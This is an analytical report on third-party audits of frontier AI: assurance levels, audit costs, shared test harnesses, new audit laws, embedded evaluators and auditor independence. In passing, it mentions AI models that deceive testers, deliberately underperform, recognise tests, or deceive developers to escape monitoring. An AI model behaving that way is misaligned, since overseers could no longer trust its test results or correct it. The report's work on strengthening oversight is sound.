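Shared software and stored results make testing cheaper, but an auditor also has to negotiate access, read internal records, question staff and defend a conclusion. The table divides an audit into eight steps, based loosely on the process Brundage and colleagues propose, and marks where a shared harness helps.

| Step | What the auditor does | What a shared harness saves |
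|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Agrees which systems, risks and claims to examine | Almost nothing |
| Obtaining access | Negotiates contracts, confidentiality terms and secure workspaces | Almost nothing |
| Building tests | Writes new tests or adapts existing ones | Most of the work if a suitable public test exists, less if the auditor needs a private one |
| Running tests | Sends the prompts, deals with failures and collects the answers | Most of the staff time, but not the computing charges |
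| Drawing out best performance | Tries other prompts, tools and settings | The labour of each trial, but not the skill of choosing what to try |
| Reviewing records and staff | Reads logs and past decisions, interviews employees | Nothing |
| Interpreting | Decides what the evidence shows about real risks | A little, if the software calculates margins of error |
| Reporting | Writes up and defends the conclusion | A little, if the software produces the tables |

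Tests can take longer than expected because of problems that Brundage and colleagues list: request limits too low for a full test, faults that appear only after hours of running, and model changes mid-test that invalidate earlier results. Companies usually give outside evaluators a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days. A harness that can repeat a failed run automatically is especially useful when time is this short.

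### Why public tests are not enough

Brundage and colleagues want audits for "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They argue that public information is not enough to justify trust in these systems. A company might use its most dangerous models only internally, or give selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. It may have good reason to keep some details secret, because criminals could use them to get around its defences. Future models may also get better at deceiving testers or deliberately underperforming, which would make their answers less informative.

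Even a correct test result can lead to a wrong conclusion about a company. Suppose an auditor finds that a chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks. The company might also run an internal version without that safeguard, or loosen a filter the week after the test. The same model might cause harm in another product that gives it more tools. A thief who stole the model's weights could run it without the chatbot's protections.

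This argument is convincing, because no number of questions to the public chatbot would reveal an internal version or poor security around the weights. But tests without inside access still have value, as Brundage and colleagues accept. An outsider who gets a public chatbot to plan a cyberattack has found a real problem.

### Four levels of assurance

Their proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

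| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system through an API, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training and testing logs, safety documents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
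| 3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment; large training runs the company did not disclose | Deception that defeats the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

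An auditor at level 1 might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The level 2 conclusion covers the company's conduct as well as the model's answers, and far more of its evidence comes from documents and people.

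In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Prices and staff

Brundage and colleagues call their prices loose estimates with "very high uncertainty" and do not break them down by task. The level 4 figure looks low because it is in the same range as level 3, yet has to cover several teams, building inspections and the destruction of sample chips to check for tampering. Invoices from completed audits, or a government's estimate of compliance costs, would be firmer evidence.

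The estimates are easier to judge as staff time. If an auditor charges $25,000 per person per month, an invented but plausible rate, $450,000 pays for one person for 18 months or six people for three months. That is a small team for a job that includes testing several versions of a system, reading documents and interviewing key staff.

Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole specialised field probably has a few hundred full-time employees. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and annual funding of £66 million. Software that saves an evaluator a week therefore saves money and also frees someone whom a developer or government may be unable to replace at any price.

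### How much a harness could save

The saving depends on how much of the bill goes on the steps that a harness shortens, and on how far it shortens them:

overall saving = share of the bill × reduction in the cost of those steps

If a harness cuts the cost of those steps by 90%, the audit costs 9% less when they make up 10% of the bill and 54% less when they make up 60%.

The table applies these shares to two jobs. In the first, a researcher runs a public model through existing benchmarks and writes up the results. The second is a level 1 audit priced at the middle of the estimated range. The shares and the price of the outside test are invented.

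| | Simple outside test | Level 1 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost without a harness | $20,000 | $450,000 |
| Share spent on building and running tests | 60% | 10% |
| Cost of those steps | $12,000 | $45,000 |
| Saving if a harness cuts it by 90% | $10,800 | $40,500 |
| Cost with a harness | $9,200 | $409,500 |
| Overall saving | 54% | 9% |

The harness saves more money on the audit but makes a much bigger difference to the outside test. A researcher with $20,000 could now test two models instead of one. The audit would cost $405,000 even if building and running the tests were free, because people would still have to negotiate access, read records and interview staff.

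A 90% cut is also optimistic, because a harness replaces programming work but doesn't reduce computing charges. If half of the outside tester's $12,000 goes to API charges, a harness that removes 90% of the other half saves $5,400, which is 27% of the total instead of 54%.

Published running costs suggest that 10% is a reasonable guess for the share of an audit's price spent on testing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent an average of about $4,400 per model on its nine agent benchmarks, roughly 1% of the price of a level 1 audit. Running every task eight times would cost about $36,000, or 6% to 12% of that price. The strongest models cost more than average to test, and staff time would add to the total. Testing could therefore take up well over 10% of the price of an audit that relied heavily on repeated agent tests, but much of the extra would be computing charges that a harness cannot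 reduce.

Neither Brundage and colleagues nor Hugging Face measured the cost of the same audit with and without a shared harness, so the size of the saving remains a guess. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's harness saved time by running many tasks at once, but this doesn't reduce the number of tokens the tester pays for. Apollo Research said it switched to the UK institute's Inspect software partly to reduce duplicated effort, which makes a saving likely but doesn't show its size.

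The saving could be larger at levels 3 and 4, where auditors monitor a company continuously and have to repeat tests whenever a system changes. Suppose a company makes 50 important changes a year, and repeating the tests after each one takes two working days by hand. A harness that cut the time to a tenth would reduce the work from 100 days a year to ten. An auditor without automatic tests would probably skip most of the repeats, and its conclusions would soon be out of date.

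### Paying for the same test several times

Hugging Face expects larger savings from sharing results. In its example, a laboratory pays for a set of agent tests, and then an academic group, an audit organisation and a journalist each pay to repeat some of them. Most of these runs use the same models and benchmarks, but testers usually publish only a final score, so the next group can't build on the individual answers. Hugging Face says academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach a technical limit. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000.

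Hugging Face also claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shortening tests combined. Its own figures don't support this for agents, because reuse would halve the bill, while the best known method of shortening agent tests already cuts it by 50% to 71%. The claim is more reasonable for benchmarks that require training a new model each time, because Hugging Face knows of no general way to shorten those. It also has an interest in the argument, because it co-hosts the coalition that runs the Every Eval Ever database.

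Auditors have to repeat some tests. At level 2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests to check that staff carried them out as described. A journalist who repeats a test that three others have run may learn little, but the first independent repeat is evidence that the developer reported its result honestly.

Complete records would let the auditor repeat only part of a test. Rerunning four of PaperBench's 20 papers, for example, would cost about $1,900 instead of $9,500. Suppose the developer had falsified its results on five of the 20. The chance that four papers chosen at random include at least one of the five is

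1 − (15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17) = 72%

The auditor would save 80% of the running cost and still have a good chance of picking a falsified result. Recognising it would be harder, because an agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time. The auditor might need several attempts at each paper to distinguish fraud from chance, which would use up some of the saving.

Stored results are also of little use to an auditor examining an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has tested. The only results available to reuse are the developer's, which the auditor is there to check.

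### When cheaper tests lead to more testing

Auditors may respond to cheaper tests by running more of them. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the cost of audits, but add that auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving.

Suppose the $45,000 for testing in the level 1 audit pays for 45 tests at $1,000 each. With a harness, each test costs $100, so the auditor could run the same 45 tests for $4,500 or spend the full $45,000 on 450 tests. If reading each result also takes $50 worth of someone's time, the extra 405 tests add $20,250, making the audit cost 4.5% more than it did without the harness.

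The extra money could be well spent. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, raising the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the chance of missing it from 37% to about one in 20,000. The harness would seem to have failed if judged only by the auditor's bill, even though the audit had become much better at finding rare failures.

But extra tests help only if they measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) links to HELM and other evaluation work, but calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want.

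### From published policies to compulsory audits

The first American laws on frontier AI mainly required disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage serious risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should publish and follow such frameworks.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper arguing for stricter rules, objects that without outside verification the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly extreme cases. It adds that a company could comply by publishing a policy of doing almost nothing. Audits would help with the first problem but not the second, because an auditor who checks only for compliance will correctly pass a company that follows a weak policy.

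By June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315, which requires independent audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* also describes a draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan that would require large developers to undergo two audits a year by state-licensed organisations, which would have some protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who fear being sued might turn down the most dangerous systems, but that badly designed protection could leave nobody liable for harm. In September, OpenAI endorsed a plan for compulsory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

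Under the bill's July text, U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a public benchmark could contribute little to some of these audits. The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An auditor would have to look for most of these incidents in the company's own logs and reports.

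California took a different approach in September, enacting two laws about the auditors themselves. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

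SB 813 grew out of a proposal for voluntary testing. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes an earlier version, backed by the nonprofit Fathom, that would have certified panels to test models and given participating companies some legal protection. A June version of the bill, published by CalMatters, gave a state agency until 1 January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating the organisations.

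Massachusetts may go further by requiring independent evaluators to check the strongest models for catastrophic risks. Its Senate approved this requirement in July, but the House version of the bill doesn't include it, and the two chambers must agree by 5 January 2027 or start again. Negotiators were still deadlocked in early December, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). Evaluators would use a harness more if the law required them to test models than if it required them to check a company's paperwork.

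California is also considering a stronger law, the Assure Act, which would put outside auditors in AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have already begun to give outsiders access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised continuing, "employee-like" access for embedded evaluators, who are outside specialists working within the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise.

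Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this. Outside evaluators have usually tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such tests could not have caught a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that risks depend on how well a company monitors its models, and that models can recognise tests. Apollo Research has an interest here because it is preparing to do this kind of work, but its point about timing is hard to dispute, since testing a finished model comes too late to prevent harm during development.

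Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started work and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

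At an invented rate of $25,000 a month each, six full-time evaluators would cost $1.8 million a year. They would make up between 12% and 29% of METR's staff, if it has not grown since January. Evaluation organizations could not supply teams of this size to many developers without hiring a lot more people.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible choices and welcomes the investigations, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

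A harness would make part of embedded evaluators' work easier to check, though it would not help them read messages or question engineers. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If the METR team kept its test code and complete records, a second team with the same access could repeat the tests and compare conclusions.

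### Who pays, and who is independent

Philanthropy and payments from AI companies currently fund evaluators, according to Brundage and colleagues. The payments create a conflict of interest. Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Banning payments that depend on the result would not be enough, because an auditor may still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again.

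Other industries often consider an auditor's independence at risk if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. That limit is hard to meet with so few frontier developers. An auditor that earned all its income equally from six of them would get about 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry could pay instead. They do not choose among them because there is little evidence about which works best.

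The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would have less reason to be lenient in the hope of being hired again, because developers could no longer choose them. But the fee is optional, so the developers most in need of an audit could stay out unless the law or their customers gave them a reason to join.

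The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out what evaluators want. Developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them. Each developer should use several evaluators and give them the same access as its own senior risk staff. Evaluators should be free to publish, apart from short-term redactions for reasons such as security and privacy, and should not lose funding over unflattering findings. The conditions are sensible, although some signatories run organisations that could be paid to do the work.

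METR states that it takes no funding from frontier developers, so the argument about its independence is mainly over personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says that he joined after the investigation had ended.

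In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. He argues that the same people appear on several of their boards, and that many of the organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI safety. Curi reports that people on the other side reply that the field is small and that former employees of AI companies are well qualified to judge those companies' models.

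Strict rules on past employment and friendships would exclude many of the few people who can do the work, and probably make audits slower and more expensive. But disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a practical compromise in which recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks while someone without those ties leads the audit.

The White House has so far preferred to let the industry regulate itself. One official told Curi that the companies have the most expertise and need to agree on what they want. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that voluntary measures depend on the companies' goodwill. Embedded evaluators also depend on that goodwill if a company can remove them.

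Shared harnesses make an auditor's independence less important for results that outsiders can reproduce. If METR reports a score on a public test of a released model, a critic who distrusts METR can rerun the test. Nobody outside the company can repeat a confidential interview or reread an internal log, so the public has to trust the auditor's account of them.
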